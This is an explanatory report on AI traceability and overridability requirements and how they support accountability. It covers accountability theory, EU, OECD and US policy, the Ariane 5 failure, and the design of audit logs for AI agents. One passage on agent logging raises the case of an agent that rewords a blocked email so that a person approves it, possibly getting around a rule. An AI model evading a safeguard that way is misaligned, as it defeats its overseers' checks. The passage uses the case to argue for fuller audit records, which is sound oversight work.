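# Traceability and Overridability Requirements for AI Systems and Their Relation to Accountability

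## Accountability and the two requirements in outline

Lawmakers, standards bodies and engineers ask for artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be traceable and overridable. An AI system is traceable when reliable records connect an outcome to what the system did, how people built it and who authorised it. It is overridable when a person with the authority to do so can reject, change, stop or reverse what it does in time to matter. The usual argument for both requirements is that someone can fairly be held accountable for an outcome only if records show what happened and somebody had the means to prevent it.

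In this report, an AI system is software, sometimes built into a machine, that takes in data and produces a prediction, text, recommendation or decision. It usually does this by applying patterns learned from earlier examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications. The system rates one applicant a poor risk, and the bank refuses her the loan. The company that developed the system and put it on the market is the provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer. If the bank also let the software write to applicants, request documents and close files by itself, the software would be an AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools with limited human involvement.

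The applicant would want to know whether a machine scored her, which facts about her it used and whether they were true. If one was false, she would need to reach somebody at the bank with the power to review the refusal and approve the loan. The bank's staff need to find out which version of the system ran that day, what data the provider trained it on and which manager set the cut-off score. They also need to be able to replace the refusal, or to switch the scoring off if the same fault has affected other applicants. A court hears the case months later and has no first-hand knowledge of what happened. The judge needs evidence that is trustworthy even though the bank, an interested party, produced it. The judge also needs to know whether anybody at the bank could have decided otherwise.

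Accountability does not require an account of every calculation. In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll (2020) draws a comparison with human bureaucracies. Explaining an official's decision in terms of neurons would be too complex to be meaningful, so bureaucracies give selective explanations based on what a particular audience needs to know. What counts as an answer also depends on how broad the question is. For a credit score, Kroll notes, one can ask whether the score predicts default, whether loan officers and applicants use it as intended, or whether lending as a whole discriminates against groups that are already worse off. A bank might be able to answer the first question well without being able to answer the last.

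### A relation with five parts

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) retells a history that starts in 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they owned. Now the authorities must give the account. Bovens, a scholar of public administration writing about the European Union (EU), complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum, which may ask for more and then judge what it has heard. The actor may be penalized or rewarded as a result.

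The actor is whoever must explain, here the bank or one of its managers. Kroll reserves this role for moral agents, including companies as well as people, so software cannot be the actor and is instead what the account is about. The forum is the person or body to whom the actor must give the account, such as a court, a regulator, an employer or the applicant herself. There are usually several forums, each asking for different information and applying different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

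The subject matter is the conduct in question. For the bank, it might be the single refusal, the choice of cut-off or the decision to buy the system. The forum judges that conduct by a standard. Bovens's list of seven elements has no separate entry for the standard, but Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, make "by which standards?" a separate question, alongside who is accountable, to whom and for what. The standard deserves its own question because a refusal can be correct under the bank's lending policy and unlawful under a discrimination statute, and the two findings call for different evidence.

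The last part is the consequence, which may be a fine, a disciplinary measure, an order to put things right, or something as informal as bad publicity. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being called to account from volunteering information. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can still be a forum if a parliament may act on the findings. Publication alone is not enough for accountability. If a bank only put its scoring formula on its website, no particular forum would have the job of reading it or the right to ask about it.

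Accountability is easily confused with causal responsibility, blameworthiness and legal liability. Causal responsibility concerns only what brought about an outcome. A mistyped salary may have caused the refusal, but a typing error cannot be held accountable. Blameworthiness adds a moral judgement. According to Kroll, an agent is blameworthy only if it could have behaved differently and acted wrongly in some way. An actor may therefore give a full account of its conduct and be found blameless, or even be praised. Legal liability is a debt to someone who has suffered harm. A company can pay that debt without explaining what it did, which is one reason Kroll warns against substituting liability for accountability.

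### Evidence for the forum, control for the actor

Traceability provides the evidence the forum needs. In most engineering, the main check comes beforehand, when engineers state a requirement, build to it and verify the result. Kroll argues that this works poorly where people dispute the rule or must interpret it, and worse where a system has formed the rule itself from data, because there was no written rule to examine. Much of the checking therefore has to happen after the event, and the forum needs records to do it. The records must accurately show what the system did and remain unaltered until the review, and the forum must be able to verify both. Kroll adds that there is no oversight at all if the organisation under review can fake its compliance. Good records also achieve little if nobody reads them or acts on them.

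Overridability gives the actor the control they need. A bank employee who could not have changed the refusal can describe it but has little to justify. The power to override is one part of human oversight. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

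Bovens, however, separates accountability from control, because a person can direct conduct by giving orders without anyone having to explain anything. None of the seven elements requires that the actor could have stopped what went wrong. On this definition, overridability is not part of the meaning of accountability. The connection must have another source, most plausibly the unfairness of judging or punishing a person who had no control. Overridability does bear directly on one part of the definition, since Bovens counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences. A court that sets aside the loan refusal is using that power, and its order has little effect if the bank cannot correct what its system did. Whether accountability needs both properties, or merely works better with them, is still open.

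The two requirements also depend on accountability. Williams and colleagues argue that ideals such as transparency have no effect unless someone can be held accountable for failing to meet them. For example, a bank has little reason to keep required logs if it faces no consequences when they are missing.

### How the two requirements entered policy

Both ideas appear in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017 in which members asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose legislation. They thought it essential to "guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". They also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic that contributed to the robot's decisions.

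*Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017), a news report published five weeks before Parliament's vote, presented kill switches as an example of the urgent rules that members wanted. In the adopted text, they appear only in an annexed charter, in a model licence under which designers should integrate "obvious opt-out mechanisms" consistent with reasonable design objectives. Under the same licence, designers should also provide tracing tools and decision steps that others can reconstruct. A voluntary code of conduct for engineers, also in the charter, describes reversibility, the ability to undo a robot's last action or a sequence of actions, as a necessary condition of controllability. Traceability received somewhat stronger support, because Parliament's recommendations for the legislation itself included an EU-wide register of advanced robots "for the purposes of traceability".

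The most revealing passage on accountability is a recital on liability. Parliament observed there that existing rules covered cases where the cause of a robot's act could be traced to a specific human agent who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. Tracing the cause takes records and avoiding the harm takes some means of control, so the two requirements were already conditions for holding a person liable. But Parliament also noted in the same recital that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable, that is, liable without proof of fault. This is an early sign that the law can impose liability even when neither condition is met.

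An expert group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* in April 2019, after a consultation on a first draft drew more than 500 comments. The guidelines list seven requirements, with traceability under transparency and human intervention under "human agency and oversight". Accountability is a separate requirement that includes auditability and redress for people harmed by a system.

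The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, instead treats traceability as a means to accountability. Under the current wording of its *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, those who develop, deploy or operate AI should ensure that datasets, processes and decisions are traceable, so that they can analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiry. The OECD issued its principles, which are not legally binding, in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024, according to *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*, so the current wording cannot be assumed to match the original. The 2024 changes listed by the OECD include mechanisms to override, repair or decommission systems that risk causing undue harm, which it presents as a matter of safety.

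The clearest pairing of the two requirements came from the US military. In February 2020, the Defense Department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) announced that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. An advisory board had spent 15 months on the list. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* reported that a 2012 directive already required human control over automated weapons but did not address broader uses of AI. "Governable" includes the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour, which covers stopping a system but not correcting a single decision. "Traceable" is further from the sense used here. It requires that relevant personnel understand the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation be open to audit. A department could satisfy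 it without keeping any record that connects a particular outcome to its cause.

### Many hands and the loss of Ariane 5

None of these texts settles who should answer for a result that many people contributed to. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Decisions pass through many people, committee members leave before their ideas take effect, and outsiders struggle to tell who contributed what. Kroll illustrates the problem with a rocket that had no AI on board.

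On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, a direct loss that Kroll puts at about $370 million. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs the sequence. The rocket carried two identical units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one on standby. Software in each unit tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, so the standby unit stopped, followed about a twentieth of a second later by the active unit. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket broke up little more than two seconds after the first shutdown, too soon for any person to have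 diagnosed the fault and taken over.

The software at fault served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, a feature used once, in 1989. They had found seven variables at risk of this kind of error but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent. Their reasoning for leaving the horizontal-velocity variable unprotected had held for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. The partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, which the supplier followed, so nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. In 1992 the project dropped a plan to include the real units in full simulations, for reasons the board considered technically valid.

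The board found that project partners "at several contractual levels" had jointly decided which variables to protect. Kroll reports that neither any individual nor any part of the development team was held directly responsible. Lack of records does not explain this. The board praised the "completeness and traceability of documents" in the programme and regarded the technical causes as established beyond reasonable doubt. It did find that the source code contained no reference to the justification for leaving the three variables exposed, which hid the assumption from outside reviewers. But even a perfect note in the code would still have pointed to a joint decision. The board's terms of reference covered causes, tests and corrective action, not finding culprits. It also recommended "clear cut authority and responsibility" among the partners, which an organisation must assign before a failure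 if records are to show it afterwards.

Bovens describes four ways a forum can respond to the problem of many hands, and they differ greatly in how much tracing they need. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account without identifying any individual. It can start with the person at the top and leave the superiors below to deal with their own staff. It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, which is quick but usually unjust outside small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by his or her own contribution, which Bovens considers the most morally adequate approach but which requires detailed records of who did what. The first approach was available in the Ariane case. Kroll remarks that the failure to single out a person was not necessarily a failure of accountability, because the European Space Agency was certainly responsible and could blame the development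 organisation as a whole in ways that changed engineering practice.

AI systems involve contributors that a rocket programme does not have. Kroll recounts how researchers built a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and found that it rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others, although doctors knew they were at higher risk. A hospital rule sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where closer treatment kept more of them alive, and the model had learned from the results. Whoever wrote the admission rule contributed to the model's error, probably without knowing that there would be a model. The contributors may also work for different companies, which makes it harder to treat "the organisation" as the actor. The bank in the loan case did not build its scoring system, and Kroll notes that software vendors often disclaim liability for their products.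 A deployer can then have no control over how the software behaves and no claim against its provider.

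## What it means for an AI system to be traceable

To trace something is to follow recorded links from it to something else, and definitions of traceability differ mainly in which links they require. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) gives the most demanding definition. It requires knowing how a system worked and also establishing how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Kroll drew on AI principles and policy documents from around the world.

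Engineering standards require less for traceability. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international standard for developing and maintaining software, which defines traceability as the degree to which a relationship can be established between two or more items, especially where one follows from the other, as a test follows from a requirement. This definition connects the products of development to each other and does not mention people or outcomes in the world.

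Engineers follow these links in both directions. According to NASA's software handbook, tracing downward from a requirement to the code and tests helps prevent engineers from overlooking the requirement. Tracing upward from the code to the requirement helps prevent functions that nobody can justify. An engineer who traced the faulty Ariane 5 software upward would have found that the reason for including it applied only to Ariane 4.

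A security control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SA-8(22) *Accountability And Traceability*, covers a different link. It requires that any action affecting security be traceable to the entity on whose behalf it happened. This takes trustworthy records and a unique identifier for each entity, so a bank whose loan officers all shared one login would not meet it. But a bank could meet it without any record of how its scoring model was developed. Kroll's definition in effect combines the link between products with the link between actions and people, and adds purpose to both.

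### The links in a trace

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. For the refused loan applicant, the refusal must be traced to one run of the scoring software, at a known time and on known inputs, and then to the version of the system that ran, including the cut-off score and any other settings. That version must then be traced to the data the provider trained it on and the choices its designers made, such as treating a recent change of address as a sign of risk.

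People make decisions at every stage. Somebody at the bank let the refusal go out, somebody approved that version for use, and somebody at the provider chose the data. The records have to identify whoever had authority over each step, who is often not the person who carried it out. A log that names only the technician who typed in the new cut-off does not show who decided on it.

A single gap can make the rest of the chain useless. Azarang describes a real case in a software delivery pipeline, the automated steps that test and release a new version of a system. The pipeline had stored fourteen records of evidence for a release, but the field identifying what the evidence was about was blank in all of them. The only remaining identifier was for the slot in which the software ran, and it was the same for two different releases. The pipeline therefore had evidence and an authorisation, but no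 way to show that the evidence concerned the version that was released. Its own checks missed the problem, which an outside tool found by reading the pipeline's published records. The cause was a wiring error that took at most a week to repair.

The equivalent at the bank would be a log that recorded the time of each refusal but not the software version. If two versions ran that day, the applicant could not find out which data had counted against her, even with excellent documentation of both.

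### Chains that cross organisations

The bank's trace runs through two companies, but there are often more. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019) considers systems made up of other systems, run by different organisations, where each component's output is the next one's input. Suppose a faulty sensor gives a wrong reading. One company's model uses the reading to make a prediction, a database stores the prediction, and another company's model acts on it. When something visibly goes wrong, it may be far from the sensor and long after the reading. Each company can usually see what happens in its own part of the system, but not what happens to the data after it passes to someone else.

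Singh and colleagues propose "decision provenance", which means recording the data flows that led to a decision, the decision itself, its consequences, and the organisations involved at each point. People can follow these records forwards as well as backwards, so a bank that discovered a fault in a credit agency's data could find every applicant whose score the fault had changed.

Decision provenance complements model inspection. An investigator first uses the data flows to find the right component and the company behind it, and inspects the model only if the records point to it. The fault may instead lie with a bad sensor or with someone who applied a sound model to the wrong task. The same records can clear a company of blame, which gives it some reason to keep them, but they can also expose it to heavy penalties. Singh and colleagues do not settle how organisations with competing interests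 would come to keep consistent, reliable records. They also note that some links, such as an employee's intent, are hard to capture technically. In 2019 decision provenance was a research proposal, and much of what was needed to support it across companies did not exist.

Provenance in its ordinary sense is narrower than traceability. It is the record of where a thing came from and what people did to it. A provider may have recorded the source and date of every entry in a training dataset, while a bank has no idea whether the model trained on it scored a particular applicant. The bank then can't trace the decision, even though the data's provenance is complete. It is hard to think of a case with traceability but no provenance, because a full trace includes the provenance of the data.

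### Transparency, observability and auditability

Policy documents disagree on how traceability fits with related concepts. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for medical imaging, reports that the European Commission's expert group made traceability part of transparency, alongside explainability and openness about a system's limitations. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) instead uses traceability as the wider term, covering development, operation, user behaviour, and auditing. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) lists traceability and auditability separately under accountability, next to "answerability", the question of who is accountable for an outcome. A system can have one of these properties and lack another, which matters more than how they are labelled.

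Transparency is about what other people can see, so a system can be traceable without being transparent. If a bank keeps complete records but shows them to nobody, the bank itself can still trace its decisions. If it instead publishes its scoring formula but keeps no record of individual decisions, its method is transparent, but nobody can trace a refusal. Kroll's 2020 chapter on accountability treats transparency as useful only insofar as it serves accountability. On that view, publishing the formula without keeping records is less useful than keeping complete records privately.

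Observability, a term from the running of large computer services, means how well operators can tell what a system is doing from signals such as error counts and response times. Bank staff who watch a dashboard may see refusals double at noon and step in within minutes, but if the bank keeps only the totals, nobody can later trace any one of those refusals. An archive that the system writes overnight is useful for an investigation six months later but doesn't help anyone catch a fault as it happens.

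Auditability requires enough surviving evidence for an outsider to decide whether the actor followed a stated rule. The bank's staff might be able to trace every refusal to the manager who set the cut-off for their own purposes, but if they can also edit the log, an outsider has no reason to believe the result. Decisions can also be auditable without being traceable. If the rule is that an employee must sign each refusal, a file of signed letters may be enough to show whether the bank complied, even if nobody knows which version of the software produced the scores.

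### Logged, explained or published

Explainability, the capacity to give reasons for an output that a person can understand, is harder to separate from traceability, because Kroll's definition asks for a "why" as well as a "how". The bank could log every input, score and version, and the provider could document all its data and design choices, but the model would still consist of millions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody could say what they represent. This system would be traceable by the engineering definitions. The Commission's expert group accepted that a particular output cannot always be explained, and said that other measures, including traceability and auditability, may then be required. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) interprets this as making traceability a minimum requirement where full explainability is not possible.

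Kroll's definition is best read as requiring reasons at the level of purpose and design, since few large models would meet it otherwise. Reasons at that level can be the useful ones. For example, an investigator who traced the pneumonia model's data back to the hospital would find the admission rule that led to its error. But even a complete trace may not provide an explanation, because it may end at a dataset in which nobody can find anything wrong.

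Now suppose the bank kept no record of the run that produced the refusal, but tells the applicant clearly that it refused her because her debts were too high for her income. An employee got this explanation by entering her details into the current version of the software. It may be accurate for that version but false for the one that refused her. Nobody can check without a record of the original run, so the decision is not traceable even though the bank has given an explanation. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, also cautions that software can attach an explanation to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one. A plausible wrong answer may come with a plausible explanation, and people tend to give extra weight to what a machine tells them.

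The social network X has released much of the code that selects posts for its users' timelines, first in 2023 and again in a large update in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how far an outsider could trace a recommendation through the roughly 615,000 lines of the 2025 version. They started from the finished timeline and followed each decision back until they reached its source or could no longer follow it in the published code. They also checked whether each component was connected to the pipeline that the product uses. They graded the components by how much an outsider can inspect: both the logic and its settings, the logic without the settings, only the request to an outside service, or only a name.

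One of their examples is a reply shown to a viewer who does not follow its author, who pays for X's blue checkmark. The code shows that the reply must be less than 48 hours old, and that its score is a weighted sum of a model's predictions for 15 kinds of engagement, such as likes and reposts. But the release includes neither the model nor the weights X uses. All 30 weights in the code default to zero, which would give every post a score of zero. Unless X has changed these numbers too, the code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the post is a reply and by 0.75 again because the viewer does not follow the author, which leaves 0.5625 of the original score. The author's paid status is also an input to the model. In the first 2023 release, it multiplied a post's score by four for followers and by two for everyone else, but its present effect is unknown.

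Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such dead ends, where code that appears to be live depends on something X did not publish. Another 36 references to missing settings were in leftover 2023 code that the product no longer reaches. Without the check for connections, they would have counted these as gaps in the live system. The public code has also had only two substantive updates since its first release, although X's chief executive spoke in March 2023 of updating the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. X published a separate, rewritten version in January 2026, which the audit did not cover.

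The release helps accountability somewhat because a regulator can now ask X for specific missing items, but it does not let an outsider trace any user's timeline. X itself may hold all the missing settings, so the audit is not evidence that X was unable to trace its own decisions. Traceability depends on who is tracing and what they can access, and a forum should be wary of a claim that a system is traceable if only the actor can trace it.

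### Whether opacity is an excuse

People build or buy software for a purpose, and at some point somebody decides that it is good enough for that purpose. A forum can examine that decision even if it cannot follow the mathematics. It can ask what the requirements were and who set them, which alternatives the designers rejected and why, and how the organisation knows that the system meets the requirements in practice. An actor might reply that it has nothing to hand over because modern AI systems are black boxes that even their makers do not understand, but Kroll's 2018 paper calls this a category error. If the bank cannot answer the forum's questions, it has used a tool without adequate grounds, and Kroll attributes this to malpractice rather than to the complexity of the software. Doctors, similarly, cannot foresee every outcome but can still be at fault for falling below a standard of care.

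Kroll describes two ways of understanding a system without an account of each calculation. One is to examine what people built the system to do and why they built it that way. The other is to compare its inputs with its outputs and with what happens afterwards. ProPublica, a news organisation, used the second method to study COMPAS, a risk score used in US bail decisions, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. An explanation of a single score would not have revealed this disparity, which is one reason Kroll doubts that an individual right to explanation would remedy opacity.

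Kroll concedes that the people who need design information for a review generally cannot get it, even though it almost always exists. Kroll also concedes that testing a system from outside can reveal harm without showing how the system causes it, and that there are mathematical limits on what anyone can learn by analysing arbitrary software.

A more basic difficulty is that the argument shows that someone must answer for the choice to use an opaque system, but does not supply the missing facts about a particular case. The bank may have excellent, well-documented reasons for buying the software, and the applicant may still never learn why it scored her as it did. This may not matter much to a forum judging the bank's lending policy, but it could matter a great deal to one deciding whether refusing her application was lawful.

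Reproducibility is the ability to run a system again and get the same result. Kroll holds that engineers can make any system fully reproducible, even one that uses randomness, because computers are deterministic machines. Bekavac and Mayer come close to denying this for Grok, the language model that X uses to label posts as spam, low quality and so on. They argue that an auditor who ran Grok again on the same post might get a different label, even if X published the model's weights and prompts. These views conflict less than they appear to, because an operator who controls the machines and records every source of randomness can in principle repeat a run, while an outsider with only the weights and prompts cannot. X's pipeline also stores one label per post and reuses it, so tracing what happened to a post requires the stored label rather than a rerun. Reruns are more useful for finding out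 how consistently Grok applies its labels.

### Tracing a release and justifying it

A flawless trace may still lead to a decision that nobody should have made. Azarang therefore separates traceability from "justifiability", which applies when a new version of an AI system moves from one environment to another, for example from testing into live use. Provenance concerns where the version came from, traceability concerns how it relates to the tests, approvals and requirements around it, and justifiability concerns whether the evidence available at the time was enough to permit the move. Of the three, only a justifiability check can block the release.

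Azarang sets four conditions, each of which requires that something stay the same between testing and use:

- The file that the engineers tested is the file that went live.
- The configuration that governs behaviour is also the same, including the model version, the instructions and the tools the system can use. Identical code connected to a different model would meet the condition on files and fail this one.
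- The test results came from this configuration and not from an earlier one.
- Somebody entitled to approve the release did so, for this version, and in the right order relative to the evidence.

Some settings should differ between a test environment and a live one, so the organisation must declare in advance which ones have to match. Otherwise, the check that compares the two environments would either block every release or compare nothing.

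The pipeline with the fourteen blank fields had test evidence and an authorisation, and the release went ahead. Under Azarang's conditions, the blank fields alone would have stopped the release, because nothing tied the evidence to the version. Few organisations could run the full check today. In a survey of 47 software platforms, Azarang found none that by default recorded an identifier computed from the whole configuration.

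The idea differs less from traceability than the new word suggests. Azarang cites a technical report that defines traceability as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing", which is already close to justification. The check is also purely formal. It can confirm that a manager approved the right version after the tests had finished, but not that the manager read the results or that the tests measured anything important. At the bank, it could block an untested scoring model, but it could determine whether the model was fair to applicants only if somebody had first turned fairness into a test with a pass mark.

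## How traceable records are built

A trace can follow only the links that someone arranged for the system to record as it ran. AI agents need many such links because one request can set off a series of searches, messages and file changes on several companies' computers. Suppose the bank has an agent for routine correspondence, and a loan officer asks it to get proof of income from an applicant. The agent opens a customer file, drafts an email, waits for a manager's approval and sends it. The next day the applicant complains that the email mentions another customer's salary.

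*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) uses a similar case to identify what an investigator must establish: what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and whether the evidence can be trusted. The paper argues that for most agents now in use, nobody could answer these questions with confidence.

### One email, step by step

A log is made up of events, which are entries that software writes when something happens. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes a small set of fields for all events to share: an identifier, the time and type of event, the system and the actor, the model, dataset and deployment involved, a free-form field for details, and a few fields that protect the entry against tampering. With the same fields everywhere, an investigator can pull out every event for one deployment between two dates. For the bank's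 email, a thorough log would contain roughly the following.

| Step | What the software writes |
|---|---|
| The officer makes the request | Time, the officer's identity, the wording of the request, a new conversation identifier |
| The bank's login service grants permission | The agent's own identity, the officer it acts for, the tools and files it may use, an expiry time |
| The model plans the task | The model that responded, the agent's version, its instructions and settings |
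| The agent opens a customer file | The tool's name, an identifier for this call, the file number requested, the data returned |
| A rule holds the draft for review | The rule, the result, the text of the draft |
| The manager approves | The manager's identity, the draft approved, the time, any conditions |
| The mail server sends the email | The call identifier, the recipient, the final text, the server's confirmation |

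These entries come from different machines. The agent may run on the bank's servers, the model on its provider's, and the mail service somewhere else. Matching them by time is unreliable, because clocks disagree and the bank may send hundreds of emails a minute. Engineers therefore use a correlation identifier, a value that the first program creates and each program passes on with its requests, so that every machine can record it in its own log. If one program fails to pass it on, the identifier can't link later entries to the earlier ones.

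OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common format for records of running software, including a draft for AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for a conversation identifier and for the agent's identifier, name and version. It also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that produced the response, which can differ. In the project's examples, a request for "gpt-4" produces a response from "gpt-4-0613". Some products already use the format. According to Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, the coding agent Claude Code sets many of these fields itself.

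The default settings would not help the bank much, though. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the record of a tool call includes the tool's name and a call identifier, but the tool's input and output are optional. Software that follows the conventions should also leave out instructions, user messages and model outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. With these defaults, the bank would know that its agent used the email tool at 10:05, but not who received the email or what it said. For live systems that handle sensitive material, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under tighter access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the log.

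Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant log entries contain, nobody can tell from the log whether the system complied, however many events it records. For example, checking the rule "no customer's salary may go to anyone else" requires a log that records whose salary the agent read and who received it.

A traceable record should also include failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a rule blocks an agent's first email, the agent changes the wording, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the approved email, an investigator can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule. Gaps are also ambiguous, since a missing approval could mean that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. Explicit entries for the start and end of each phase might resolve this,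 but Nian and colleagues regard it as an open problem.

### Who the agent was acting for

If the agent logs in with the loan officer's password, its entries look exactly like hers. The usual remedy is to give the agent its own identity and a delegation record that shows who authorised it, what it may do and until when. The agent can then have narrower permissions than the officer, such as access to only this applicant's file for the next hour, even though she may be able to open any customer's. In the example, that limit would have prevented the mistake as well as documented it.

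Identifying the software behind each action is a large task. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that software identities of all kinds already outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1 in companies. The paper recommends SPIFFE, a standard that gives each piece of running software an identity that other machines can verify cryptographically. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes tools that apply this approach to agents by identifying the agent at every tool call and logging the call.

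The same log should also record people's decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* treats an approval as an event with an owner, a reason, a scope, any conditions and references to supporting documents. It treats waivers the same way, so if a manager lets a team skip a control until Friday, the log gets an entry with an expiry date. The prototype includes a form that compliance staff can fill in without touching code. An auditor can then check whether the approval came before the release without searching through old emails.

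Delegation is hardest to record when agents pass work to each other. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call, but not who started the task or how the add-on was chosen. Kurtz and Krawiecka find the same weakness in A2A, a protocol Google published in April 2025 to help agents from different organisations find each other and share work. The protocol lets agents delegate access, but doesn't yet provide a cryptographically verifiable record of who is accountable for it.

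### What identifies the system that acted

The log also has to identify the agent precisely enough for someone to reconstruct it later. This requires details of the source code, instructions, tool definitions, document-retrieval settings, runtime settings and environment, as well as the model name.

Most systems identify versions with a label, such as "2.3" or a date, but the contents can change while the label stays the same. A content-addressed identity avoids this problem because it is computed from the contents. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, changing even a comma gives a different one, and the function is designed so that finding two files with the same digest is impractical. To identify a whole agent, an engineer can compute a digest for each part and then a digest of the list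 of those digests. An organization would still have to keep the files, because nobody can reconstruct them from a digest.

Azarang gives several examples of labels going wrong. One organisation's records had correct digests throughout but the wrong release name for twelve releases in a row. On the largest public registry of AI models, about 41 per cent of changes to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. Vercel, a hosting company, never changes a deployment once it is made, but a customer's routing rules can switch the model that answers without creating a new deployment. Labels matter less for simple systems. A digest of the source code is enough if the model is fixed, the instructions are part of the source code, the tools never change and the agent retrieves no documents.

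Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms in 2026 and found that none records a content-addressed identity for the full configuration by default. Twenty of the platforms build and release software, and the other 27 host models or agents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. For each of four kinds of record, Azarang graded whether a platform writes it by default, writes it only if the customer turns on a separate feature, or offers no such record in the pages consulted. A second pass graded all 188 items again without access to the first grades.

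| Record | Default on software-release platforms (of 20) | Default on model and agent platforms (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the released file or model | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved the release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Where the build, model or configuration came from | 0 | 11 |
| Content-addressed identity of the full configuration | 0 | 0 |

Two of the 27 model and agent platforms offer something close to the missing identity as an option, but neither covers the whole configuration. Sixteen give the configuration a fixed version label by default, though that number may already be out of date because OpenAI had planned to shut down its versioning service on 30 November 2026. Approval records are also rarer on the model and agent platforms, often because whoever deploys the agent doesn't need anyone else's permission.

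The count of zero is better supported than the other counts. The two passes agreed on that question for all 20 release platforms and for 23 of the 27 others. In each of the four disagreements, the first pass had credited a platform with a default record and the blind pass had not, which is the opposite of the error that bias towards the headline result would produce. But Azarang worked alone and used the same AI model, Anthropic's Claude, for both passes, so both may have made the same mistakes. Vendors may also overstate what their products record, which would make the count of sixteen too high but would not weaken the zero.

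Azarang also examined 30 public software repositories on GitHub. Fifteen had adopted tools for attestations, which are signed statements that link a released file's digest to the build that produced the file. The other fifteen were busy, popular projects. Azarang compared what each project promised in its release instructions with what its published records could prove.

All fifteen adopters promised test results or build evidence tied to a specific file. Only seven had releases that an outsider could check, and five of those kept the promise. Seven of the other eight had released only source code on GitHub, with no finished file. Their finished files and attestations may be on sites the study didn't cover, but nothing in the GitHub records pointed to them. These figures depend partly on a rule that Azarang added after the grading, which moved source-only releases from "fell short" to "undetermined".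 The two grading passes had also agreed on only 19 of the 30 repositories, although both identified the same five successes. The study covered only conventional software releases, so it can't show how often agents' full configurations go unrecorded.

### Making alterations visible

The log belongs to the organisation whose conduct is in question, so an investigator needs some way to tell whether anyone has edited it. A common method is the hash chain, in which each entry's digest depends on the one before:

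hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ is the digest stored with it, H is the hash function, and ‖ means that one string directly follows the other. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value instead.

Suppose the applicant's file is number 181, but the agent opened number 118. The table shows a three-entry log with invented two-character digests (real ones are much longer). Someone at the bank changes 118 to 181 in the log to hide the mistake.

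| Entry | Stored digest | Digest recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Officer requests proof of income | 4c | 4c |
| 2. Agent opens file 118 (changed to 181) | a9 | 5e |
| 3. Agent sends email | 17 | d0 |

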